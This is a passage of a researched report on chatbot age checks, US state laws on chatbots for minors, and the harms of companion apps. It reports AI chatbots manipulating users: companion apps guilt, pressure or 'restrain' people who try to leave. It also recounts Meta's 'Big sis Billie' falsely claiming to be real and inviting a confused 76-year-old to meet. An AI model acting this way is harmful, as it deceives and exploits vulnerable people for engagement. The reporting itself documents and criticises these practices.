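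If age estimates had a mean error of even two years, many 17-year-olds would pass a cut-off at 18, since an overestimate of one year is enough. Services therefore set a "challenge age" above the legal one. British shops do this for alcohol sales by asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification. A website that uses Challenge-25 accepts people whose estimated age is 25 or more and sends everyone else to a second check, such as a document check.

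For the same Yoti algorithm, with the good office photographs and a legal age of 18, Hanaoka and colleagues report this trade-off:

| Challenge age | Under-18s who pass | Adults sent to a second check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 25 | 1.6% | 9.2% |
| 28 | 0.4% | 15.2% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 21.6% |

The first column covers ages 13 to 17 and gives less weight to the younger ones. The second weights every age from 18 to 71 equally, which hides how often the youngest adults fail the check. Under Challenge-25, the algorithm passed only about 9% of 18-year-olds, so more than nine in ten would need another way to prove their age. It passed 6.7% of 17-year-olds but 1.0% of 14-year-olds, so a vendor who tests mainly on younger children will report a lower rate of children wrongly passed.

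Error rates also vary by sex and region of birth. At the same challenge age, the Yoti algorithm wrongly passed about 11% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, 12% of those born in East Asia and 5% of those born in Eastern Europe. For boys the figures were 1.2%, 2.0% and 0.6%. Some of these groups are small, and the figure for East African girls has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Most algorithms passed more girls than boys, though one from the company Neurotechnology passed more boys. Overestimating a child's age is more dangerous than underestimating it because the child loses protection, and on this evidence that would happen more often to girls from some regions than to boys from the same regions.

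NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. It does not measure skin tone, which its researchers consider technically hard to recover from photographs. They also expect the software to respond to many other features, such as cheekbones and eyebrows. The results therefore cannot show how much of a gap between groups comes from skin tone.

The software is improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that differences between groups had narrowed among the newest algorithms by May 2026, and that the best one wrongly passed 1.7% of under-age people at Challenge-25, plus or minus one percentage point. That figure should not be compared with the table above, since NIST reports several versions of this measure. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* covers an earlier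 update, in which the lowest mean error for South Asian women was 2.5 years. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) reports that the rankings change with the age group, demographic mix, image resolution and threshold. A company choosing software for a chatbot should look at the results for teenagers on poor-quality photographs, whatever the overall ranking.

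Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, which the government commissioned before it barred under-16s from holding social media accounts, looked at dozens of products in 2025. Its final report put the accuracy of face estimation at 92% for people aged 18 or over, but said mistakes were inevitable within a buffer of two or three years around the age of 16. It also found some systems less accurate for non-white users and for women and girls near the cut-off. This is consistent with NIST's results, although NIST measures how many children get through the check, which the 92% figure does not. The trial concluded that age checks could work but that no single method suited every service.

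A parent cannot use these figures to predict how the software will treat one particular child. NIST tested algorithms on years of daily self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina and found that they kept overestimating his age, often by about five years. A 15-year-old who looks 20 to the software may likewise pass every time. Estimates can also shift from moment to moment. In a one-minute video of a NIST researcher, they changed when he talked, smiled, frowned or took off his glasses. Such small changes can decide the result for someone near the cut-off, so a service that allows unlimited attempts gives a child many chances to pass by luck. NIST did not test make-up, disguises or other attempts to fool the software, so its error rates are for people who were not trying to cheat.

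### California's age signal

California's method involves no age estimation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's Digital Age Assurance Act in October 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act puts the first duty on the company that supplies the operating system, such as Apple, Google or Microsoft.

When a parent sets up a phone for a daughter, the operating system must ask for her age or date of birth. It then assigns her to one of four age bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. When she downloads and opens an app, the developer must request her age band, and the operating system sends it without her birth date. From then on, the law treats the developer as knowing her age range. Some laws, such as California's chatbot law, impose duties towards users a company knows to be minors, and a chatbot company could no longer claim not to know. The attorney general can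 seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

The Act does not require anyone to check the date, so the signal is still self-declared, but a parent is more likely to be the one declaring it, and does so once for all apps. This works best for a young child with her own new phone, and badly for a teenager who sets up her own device or for a family tablet registered to the father. If an app's developer has clear and convincing evidence that the user is a different age, it must go by that evidence. A child's repeated statement that she is 13 might meet that standard, but a behavioural estimate may not.

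The Act covers applications, so a child can avoid the age check by using a browser. If the daughter opens ChatGPT's app, OpenAI must request her age band. If she visits the ChatGPT website in Safari or Chrome, the browser's developer receives the signal instead. As signed, the Act does not require the browser to pass the band on to websites or give websites a way to request it. OpenAI would have to rely on a typed birth date and its own prediction. Legislators could close the gap by making browsers forward the band, but then every website, including badly run and foreign ones, could learn which visitors are children.

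### Evidence on circumvention

The United Kingdom has required strong age checks for pornography and some other harmful material since July 2025. People can avoid the checks with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. Ofcom, the UK regulator, reported that daily use of VPN apps more than doubled after the checks began, then fell to about 900,000 users by November, still above the earlier level. Those users include adults who did not want to show their face to a pornography site, so the increase does not measure how many children avoided the checks.

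David Lang and colleagues found a similar pattern in US states with such laws in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025). Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a large site that did not comply rose by 48% and searches for VPNs rose by about 24%. Much of the demand apparently moved to the site without age checks. The search data do not show users' ages either, but a child who moves to a site with fewer safeguards is no safer than before.

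A VPN is less useful for evading ChatGPT's age checks than a pornography site's, because it hides a user's location but doesn't change their behaviour, which OpenAI's age prediction mainly relies on. Teenagers also have less reason to evade ChatGPT's checks, because ChatGPT for Teens still helps with homework and answers most questions, whereas a pornography site blocks them completely. But they can still move to a companion app with weaker checks, and those who most want an intimate or unfiltered conversation have the strongest reason to do so.

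### Privacy and exclusion

Critics of age checks object that adults must hand over sensitive data to use lawful services, and that this data will eventually leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a customer-service contractor may have exposed identity photographs of about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. Persona's seven-day deletion is a reasonable response because deleted data cannot leak, but users have to trust that the deletion happens. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* also criticises OpenAI for promoting the selfie step as fast and simple without plainly labelling it as biometric.

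Face estimation can avoid most of this. It does not need to identify anyone, and the software can discard the photograph once it has an estimate. Some products never send the photograph anywhere. *New Incode age estimation tool processes biometrics on-device* (McConvey, 2026) describes one that runs on the user's phone. This approach is less secure, because the service has to trust a result from a device that the user controls.

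Behavioural prediction profiles every user, including the adults it classes correctly, although it seems the least intrusive option because it requires no document. People tell chatbots about illness, sex and debt. OpenAI already stores these conversations and scans them for safety, so prediction may add little data collection, but it does add an inference about the person. That inference can change without the user doing anything unusual, and an outsider cannot check it as they could a birth date on a passport.

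One objection to age checks is that they exclude adults who fail every test. A 19-year-old migrant may look 16, have no document that the checking company accepts and own a phone too old for a digital credential. Services can help by offering several ways to prove age and by letting people cover the parts of a document that the check does not need, as OpenAI does for identity numbers. The result of failing matters most. ChatGPT would usually keep him on the teen version, with some topics restricted, while a service that admits only verified adults would refuse him access.

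## California's and New York's chatbot laws for minors

Knowing that a user is a child protects her only if the service then treats her differently. Until recently, American law mostly let companies decide whether to do so. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states that year.

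The two most comprehensive laws take different approaches. California's Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, requires companies to assess and reduce risks to children and submit to audits. New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October, bans twelve kinds of chatbot feature. Business groups opposed both bills, but few legislators did. California's Senate approved the final text by 39 votes to 0, and New York's Assembly passed its bill unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

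### What California already required

California's first chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. Operators, the companies that make these chatbots available, must tell users that they are not talking to a human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also publish a protocol for blocking suicide and self-harm content and referring users in crisis to a helpline.

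Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* lists three further duties that applied only when an operator knew that a user was a minor. The operator had to disclose that the user was talking to AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.

Adam's Law, or SB 1119, repeals the duties to users known to be minors and replaces them with a much longer set. The repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027. Going by the statute's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), California will have fewer rules specific to children for those six months. The general notice and the suicide protocol stay in force.

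### What Adam's Law adds

The new law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots because it depends on what a system can do, not how the company markets it.

An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. In an app, it uses the age band that the phone's operating system sends, even though that signal is unchecked. In a browser, it must usually meet the stricter standard in California's 2024 social media law, and draft regulations under that law treat a typed birth date as insufficient. A company that excludes children must still check ages and publish its method, but it is exempt from nearly all the other requirements.

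From July 2027, a company that lets children use its chatbots must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially changed one. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The company must describe its tests, justify any decision to rely only on public benchmarks, and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. Psychological harm counts only if it would be severe for "a reasonable child", an odd standard because the children most at risk are already in crisis. The company does not have to publish the assessment, but it must publish a child safety policy that describes its safeguards in general terms.

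The crisis protocol must include a clear referral to a helpline. If the company determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent or offer to connect the child directly to a crisis line. If it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of her conversations with the chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years.

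By default, the chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation to another or send push notifications. A child can use it for at most an hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Adam Raine was allegedly spending nearly twice that daily limit on ChatGPT. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so they stay in place if no parent links one. Parents must also be able to block a child under 16 from using the chatbot at all. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the company can leave memory on if it has effective controls to keep safeguards from weakening in long conversations, a problem OpenAI has acknowledged.

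Adam's Law also requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from doing fourteen things with a child, including encouraging self-harm, claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest and encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

A company needs its first audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. It also needs one before any substantial change that it has assessed as riskier for children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including most makers of dedicated companion apps, are exempt until 2032. The auditor reports on whether the company has set up and followed policies that meet the law. The attorney general gets a summary and can request the full report for cause, but the public sees only a high-level summary.

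The statute contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 2027. Both have the same deadlines and revenue threshold, but only the longer one sets rules for the auditor's independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits by mid-September, so the shorter version may apply.

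Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting on the child's behalf, can sue over breaches of the rules on crises, default settings, notices and forbidden behaviour. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. The law gives families no right to sue over a missing risk assessment or audit.

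### What New York forbids

New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) makes it unlawful to offer certain features to a minor or to anyone whose age the company has not checked. It does not require a risk assessment, safety policy or audit. California has a weaker or narrower rule for most of these features.

| New York forbids features that | Nearest rule in Adam's Law |
| --- | --- |
| Suggest that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | Reasonable measures against claims to be human, sentient or capable of emotion |
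| State or imply a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure | Reasonable measures against simulated romance and claims of a special relationship |
| Present replies as the chatbot's personal opinions or emotional appeals, even on request | No rule on opinions; reasonable measures against asking for money to keep the relationship going |
| Flatter the user or engage in sycophancy | Reasonable measures against excessive praise that is out of proportion to the context |
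| Raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response | No direct equivalent |
| Use health or personal information from more than 12 hours ago or an earlier session | Memory off by default, with an exception for safety |
| Deceive minors about the chatbot being a machine without feelings | Repeated notices that the child is talking to AI |
| Simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation | No equivalent |
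| Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Reasonable measures against encouraging these, and a crisis protocol |
| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | Reasonable measures against discouraging a child from telling an adult about health or safety concerns, or telling her to hide her use |
| Put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails | Time limits, and reasonable measures against discouraging breaks |
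| Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Reasonable measures against obscene and abusive material |

New York's law covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts chatbots for customer service, research or technical help only if they cannot respond on other topics. A tutor that can discuss only algebra might qualify, but ChatGPT could not. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) also says the definition is broad, but cautions that no ruling has confirmed that it covers general-purpose chatbots. Supporters wanted the law to cover them, and Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) argues that children who come for homework help move on to personal topics.

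Until the attorney general's regulations are ready, companies may accept a user's own word about age only if the user admits to being a minor, so the self-declared age signal from a phone may not be enough. Companies must offer more than one way of checking age, including one that does not need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous, and must delete the data immediately. If a proper check mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult, he gets the adult version, but the company has not broken the law because it checked and had no actual knowledge that he was a minor.

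Only the attorney general can enforce the law. She can seek civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, damages, the company's profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The bill's first version, from January 2026, also let affected users sue, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. The final text omits that right but does not prevent families from bringing ordinary negligence or product liability claims.

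Companies have to comply with New York's law from 1 January 2027, according to the bill text. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, and the Associated Press report by Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, give the same date, though Bot Mutiny mentions a news report that gave 1 June. The legislature could still change the date. The Senate's page for the bill lists an approval memo, in which New York governors sometimes record changes that legislators have agreed to pass later.

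### One conversation under both laws

Suppose that in late 2027 a 15-year-old asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with her essay on *Macbeth*, then tells it that she has nobody to sit with at lunch.

In California, her phone places her in the 13-to-15 age band, so she gets the child settings. The chatbot reminds her that it is an AI and stops after an hour unless a parent has changed the limit, even if the essay is unfinished. It can sympathise about lunch and suggest that she talk to a parent or a school counsellor. The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming a special understanding of her or encouraging her to depend on it for comfort. Loneliness alone does not call for a crisis referral.

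California's law is unclear on at least two points. A company might argue that a child's version with memory switched off cannot sustain a relationship and so is not a companion chatbot, although this would defeat the law's purpose. It is also unclear whether a child under 16 may reopen a chat from the previous day. Under the law, saved chats do not count as memory for users aged 16 or over, which implies that they might for younger users.

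New York's law could affect the essay help itself. If she asks which of two opening sentences is better and the chatbot says it prefers the second, it has given a personal opinion. Saying that the second sentence states her argument sooner is probably safe. Praise for a good paragraph might count as flattery, and a chatbot that calls itself her tutor might be implying a professional relationship.

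When she brings up lunch, the chatbot may respond to what she wrote, but "I'm sorry to hear that" could suggest human emotion. Asking how long this has been going on might go beyond a direct response, though a school counsellor would ask that. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives the example of a chatbot that tells a child it is proud of her for sharing something, which could be encouragement or illegal flattery. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays this example and another in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar with peanuts. The chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn her.

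The same rule creates a more serious problem for suicide prevention. If the girl had written on Tuesday that she wanted to hurt herself, the chatbot apparently could not use that message on Wednesday. OpenAI's safety summaries are designed to carry such warnings between chats. California's safety exception would allow them, but New York's text has no such exception. S9051B also does not require a referral to a helpline. New York's 2025 companion law does, and it remains in force, but it defines the chatbots it covers more narrowly.

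### A duty to assess against a list of bans

Outsiders can check compliance with New York's list more easily than compliance with California's law. The New York attorney general's staff can open an account as a 15-year-old, as campaign groups already do, and record what the chatbot writes. The law also requires a website for public complaints. In California, much of the evidence is in documents that only the company and the auditor it pays see in full, and no audit is due before 2029. An audit of policies can also miss dangerous answers from a chatbot whose company follows its own procedures, though the auditor must describe how the company tested whether its safeguards work.

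However, a risk assessment can identify a danger that legislators did not think of. New York's attorney general can add features to the list by regulation, but only those that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

The bigger difficulty with the bans is that no company can guarantee that its chatbot will never flatter anyone, because language models learn tendencies. New York's definition applies to features that produce a forbidden output "at any point" in a conversation. If a chatbot sent a million replies a day to minors in the state and flattered them in one reply out of 10,000, it would produce 100 forbidden replies daily. The maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day if each reply counted as a violation, but the law does not define what counts as a single violation. A company could argue that a stray reply is not a "design feature", but Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy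 Forum considers this uncertain too. California's "reasonable measures" standard suits the technology better, because a company has a defence if it tested properly and fixed the problems it found.

A strict ban still makes sense for some items on New York's list. No child benefits from a chatbot that promotes suicide or tells her to keep their conversations secret, so a company has little reason to allow even a small chance of either. Praise and follow-up questions are different, because the same words can help one child and make another dependent on the chatbot. A law that combined New York's strictness on the worst outputs with California's flexibility on warm replies would probably work better than either state's approach alone.

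### Vague wording and lost support

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that New York's categories are broad and somewhat undefined, and that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and forbidden behaviour begins. The attorney general can address part of this criticism by issuing regulations with examples, but she has little time before January. The legislature could also add a safety exception to the memory rule more easily than she could by regulation.

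Companies may respond to vague rules by removing more than the law requires. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, predicted in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its memo on an earlier draft, that the bill would effectively bar minors from useful tools. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, warned that companies might restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, had already argued in *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation With State Legislation* (2025) that companions can offer tutoring without judgement and a safe place to explore one's personality.

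Many young people would notice if chatbots stopped offering emotional support. In a RAND survey cited in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026), 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Neither law forbids chatbots from discussing these feelings, and California's expressly protects age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. But a cautious company could decide it is safest for its chatbot to refuse to discuss such feelings with lonely teenagers, some of whom may have nobody else they are willing to tell.

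The technology trade group CCIA (2026) objected that New York's bill treats a 16-year-old researching a school project like a 7-year-old, and proposed covering only children under 13. Teenagers need more freedom than small children, and California's rules on memory make some allowance for this. But a limit of 13 would have excluded Adam Raine, who was 16, and Megan Garcia's son, who was 14.

Smaller companies also complain about the cost. The American Innovators Network objected that a companion bill, AB 2023, would burden startups disproportionately, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Adam's Law exempts smaller companies from audits for several years, but not from the risk assessment or the default settings. The Children's Advocacy Institute told the Assembly that AB 2023 did not go far enough.

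### Free speech

Tech:NYC also believes New York's vague language raises First Amendment concerns. A court would first have to decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, a question the judge in *Garcia* left open. If it is, New York's list is vulnerable because it restricts replies based on their content. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such laws, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means.

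The states' best recent precedent is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that a state may keep such material from children and may therefore require proof of age, which burdens adults only incidentally. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which is more lenient than strict scrutiny. Under this test, a law must serve an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

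*Paxton* therefore helps California and New York defend age checks for sexual content. It does not settle whether they can require them before a conversation about *Macbeth* or loneliness, because children have a constitutional right to receive most speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to let the state create a new category of speech unprotected for children. Opponents can argue that flattery and personal opinions are much closer to violent games than to pornography.

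The states can reply that they are regulating the design of a commercial product, not the ideas a child may encounter. This argument is convincing for a chatbot that claims to be human, since companies have little right to deceive customers about what they are selling. California's time limits are also easier to defend because they apply whatever the conversation is about. The argument is much weaker for New York's ban on opinions, which would cover a chatbot that recommends one novel over another. Both laws let courts strike down an invalid provision and keep the rest, so the rest of New York's law could survive without the ban.

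Adults also object that they must prove their age or accept a child's version of a lawful service. New York's requirements for deletion and an alternative to government identification reduce this burden but do not remove it. Both laws may also face federal pressure against state regulation of AI.

### Evidence that such rules reduce harm

Most of these duties begin in 2027, so nobody has been able to measure their effect on children yet. SB 243 has been in force for nearly a year, but companies don't start reporting to California's suicide-prevention office until July 2027. They will report how often they referred users to crisis services, which does not show whether those users became safer.

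Some evidence supports the reasoning behind individual rules. OpenAI found that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which is a good argument for limiting a session to an hour. It is a weaker argument for a daily limit, because starting a new conversation restores the stronger safeguards.

From 2019, China limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues studied about seven billion hours of play and found no reduction in heavy gaming afterwards, although their data did not separate children from adults. California's limits could similarly fail if children use a parent's account or another company's chatbot. The search data from states with age checks for pornography suggest that some users would switch chatbots.

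Similar laws take effect in nine other states during 2027, so researchers will be able to compare states before and after each start date. Suicides are too rare, and have too many other influences, for one state's annual figures to reveal a modest effect. Researchers could more easily run the same test conversations from teenagers' accounts in several states and count the harmful replies. That would show whether the laws change what chatbots write to children, but researchers would need to follow children over time to find out whether they are better off.

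## Companion apps that play on attachment

The newest American chatbot laws mostly protect minors, but many adults also become attached to chatbots, especially on apps built for companionship. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that Chai and Replika have millions of active users. It also cites an earlier study which found that about half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Most such apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so their makers generally gain when users stay longer.

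*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps reply when users say goodbye. This is a good moment to look for manipulation because the user has just made clear that she wants to leave.

### How the apps respond to a goodbye

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and among the most engaged users the share exceeded 50%.

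The main audit covered six popular apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, starting a new account or conversation each time. Two people then independently sorted the replies into six tactics.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
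| --- | --- | --- |
| Premature exit | Makes the user feel she is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 16% |
| Restraint | Suggests, often in roleplay, that the user may not leave | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not sent one | 3% |

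The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. PolyBuzz used at least one in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, is a mental health app from a public benefit corporation. None of its 200 replies was manipulative, so a companion app can evidently do without these tactics.

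The 37.4% includes mild replies as well as alarming ones. A human friend might also say "You're leaving already?", and the researchers had no human conversations for comparison. On Character.AI, users write the characters, so a clingy reply may partly reflect a clingy character description. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the tactics come from training, developers' instructions or something nobody planned.

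### What the replies did to users

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange from an invented app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to stop using it and to criticise it to others.

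| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Would quit the app | Would criticise it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

The study's best-known finding is that manipulation raised engagement up to 14-fold, but from a very small base. The figure refers to the messages people sent after the chatbot wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they left. These people stayed about 80 seconds longer than those who got a neutral goodbye. Some of that extra engagement is ordinary conversation, since anyone told there is one more thing will probably ask what it is.

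The researchers attribute the extra messages to curiosity and, after the pushier replies, to anger, rather than to enjoyment. They also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% of participants answered politely. One person, whom the chatbot had "grabbed by the arm", offered to talk again after eight that evening. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it does not depend on a long relationship.

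Almost all the loss of trust came from the cruder tactics. Restraint and emotional neglect raised people's intention to quit by 28 and 24 points, while the reply that kept people longest had no measurable effect on it. A company that judged replies only by engagement and complaints would keep that one. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at detecting this tactic. In his own data, though, participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but did not hold it against the app. According to a summary of the research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), curiosity has less effect on people who perceive an intention to manipulate them. The participants' ratings come from a single invented exchange, however, and people who say they would quit an app often don't.

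### Relief from loneliness, and dependence

De Freitas has also produced some of the best evidence in favour of AI companions. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), he and other colleagues found that talking to one eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. People who chatted for 15 minutes a day felt less lonely over a week, apparently because they felt heard.

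Longer trials have been less encouraging. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 people to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot made no significant difference to their social health or relationships. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, reports larger trials, with 3,532 people in all, that varied how strongly a model's responses encouraged a relationship with the user. The trials found signs that people kept wanting to use the model, but no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health after a month.

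The evidence of dependence is harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Cathy Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of 981 adults who used ChatGPT. Those who used it most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

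Together, these studies make short-term relief fairly credible but lasting benefit doubtful. They provide little evidence about the people most at risk. A volunteer who chats for ten minutes at a researcher's request is unlike someone who turns to a companion every night because he has nobody else. In HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, De Freitas explains users' bonds with companions through attachment theory, which psychologists developed to describe how children bond with their caregivers. A companion that claims to need its user encourages the user to look after it as well as seek comfort from it.

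Attachment also leaves users exposed to the company's business decisions. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, some users reported reactions resembling grief. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, treats the risk that a company will discontinue a companion as a separate danger. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Character.AI is in bankruptcy, and a bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes users' chat histories. The deal depends on transferring those histories without asking the users again.

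### Thongbue Wongbandue and Meta's rules

Unlike the participants in the farewell experiments, who knew that Jessie was software, Thongbue Wongbandue was not sure what he was talking to. He was a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey who had had a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening for him. He exchanged messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, draws on the full transcript, which his family provided.

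Wongbandue's conversation with the chatbot, Billie, runs to only about a thousand words. He at first addressed Billie as a sister, and he never asked for romance. The chatbot flirted with him, said it had feelings for him and suggested meeting in person. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused, and he repeatedly asked whether she was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" the chatbot replied. It then gave him an address in New York and a door code.

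On 25 March 2025, after his family had tried for hours to keep him at home, he hurried out in the dark to catch a train. He fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. The fall was an accident, but he would not have been making the journey without the invitation. His daughter believes that he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. The chat began with a notice that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under her name, beside the blue check mark that Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

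Meta's internal rules did not forbid any of this. The company's *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a document of more than 200 pages, set out for staff and contractors what its chatbots could do. It placed no restriction on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. It also allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Two people told Horwitz that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring.

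Meta removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and called them erroneous. In August 2025 it still allowed its chatbots to give false information and engage in romantic roleplay with adults. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Billie was still suggesting dates, this time to a Reuters reporter. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, but this would not have protected Wongbandue, who was 76.

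### The EU's bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI. Two of its bans, which have applied since February 2025, come close to covering these cases. A company that breaks either one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To prove a breach, a regulator has to establish every element in the relevant column.

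| Element | Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Article 5(1)(b): exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct | Placing an AI system on the EU market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion | The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour |
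| Decision | The person decides something they would not otherwise have decided | No separate requirement |
| Harm | Significant harm to that person or others, actual or reasonably likely | The same |

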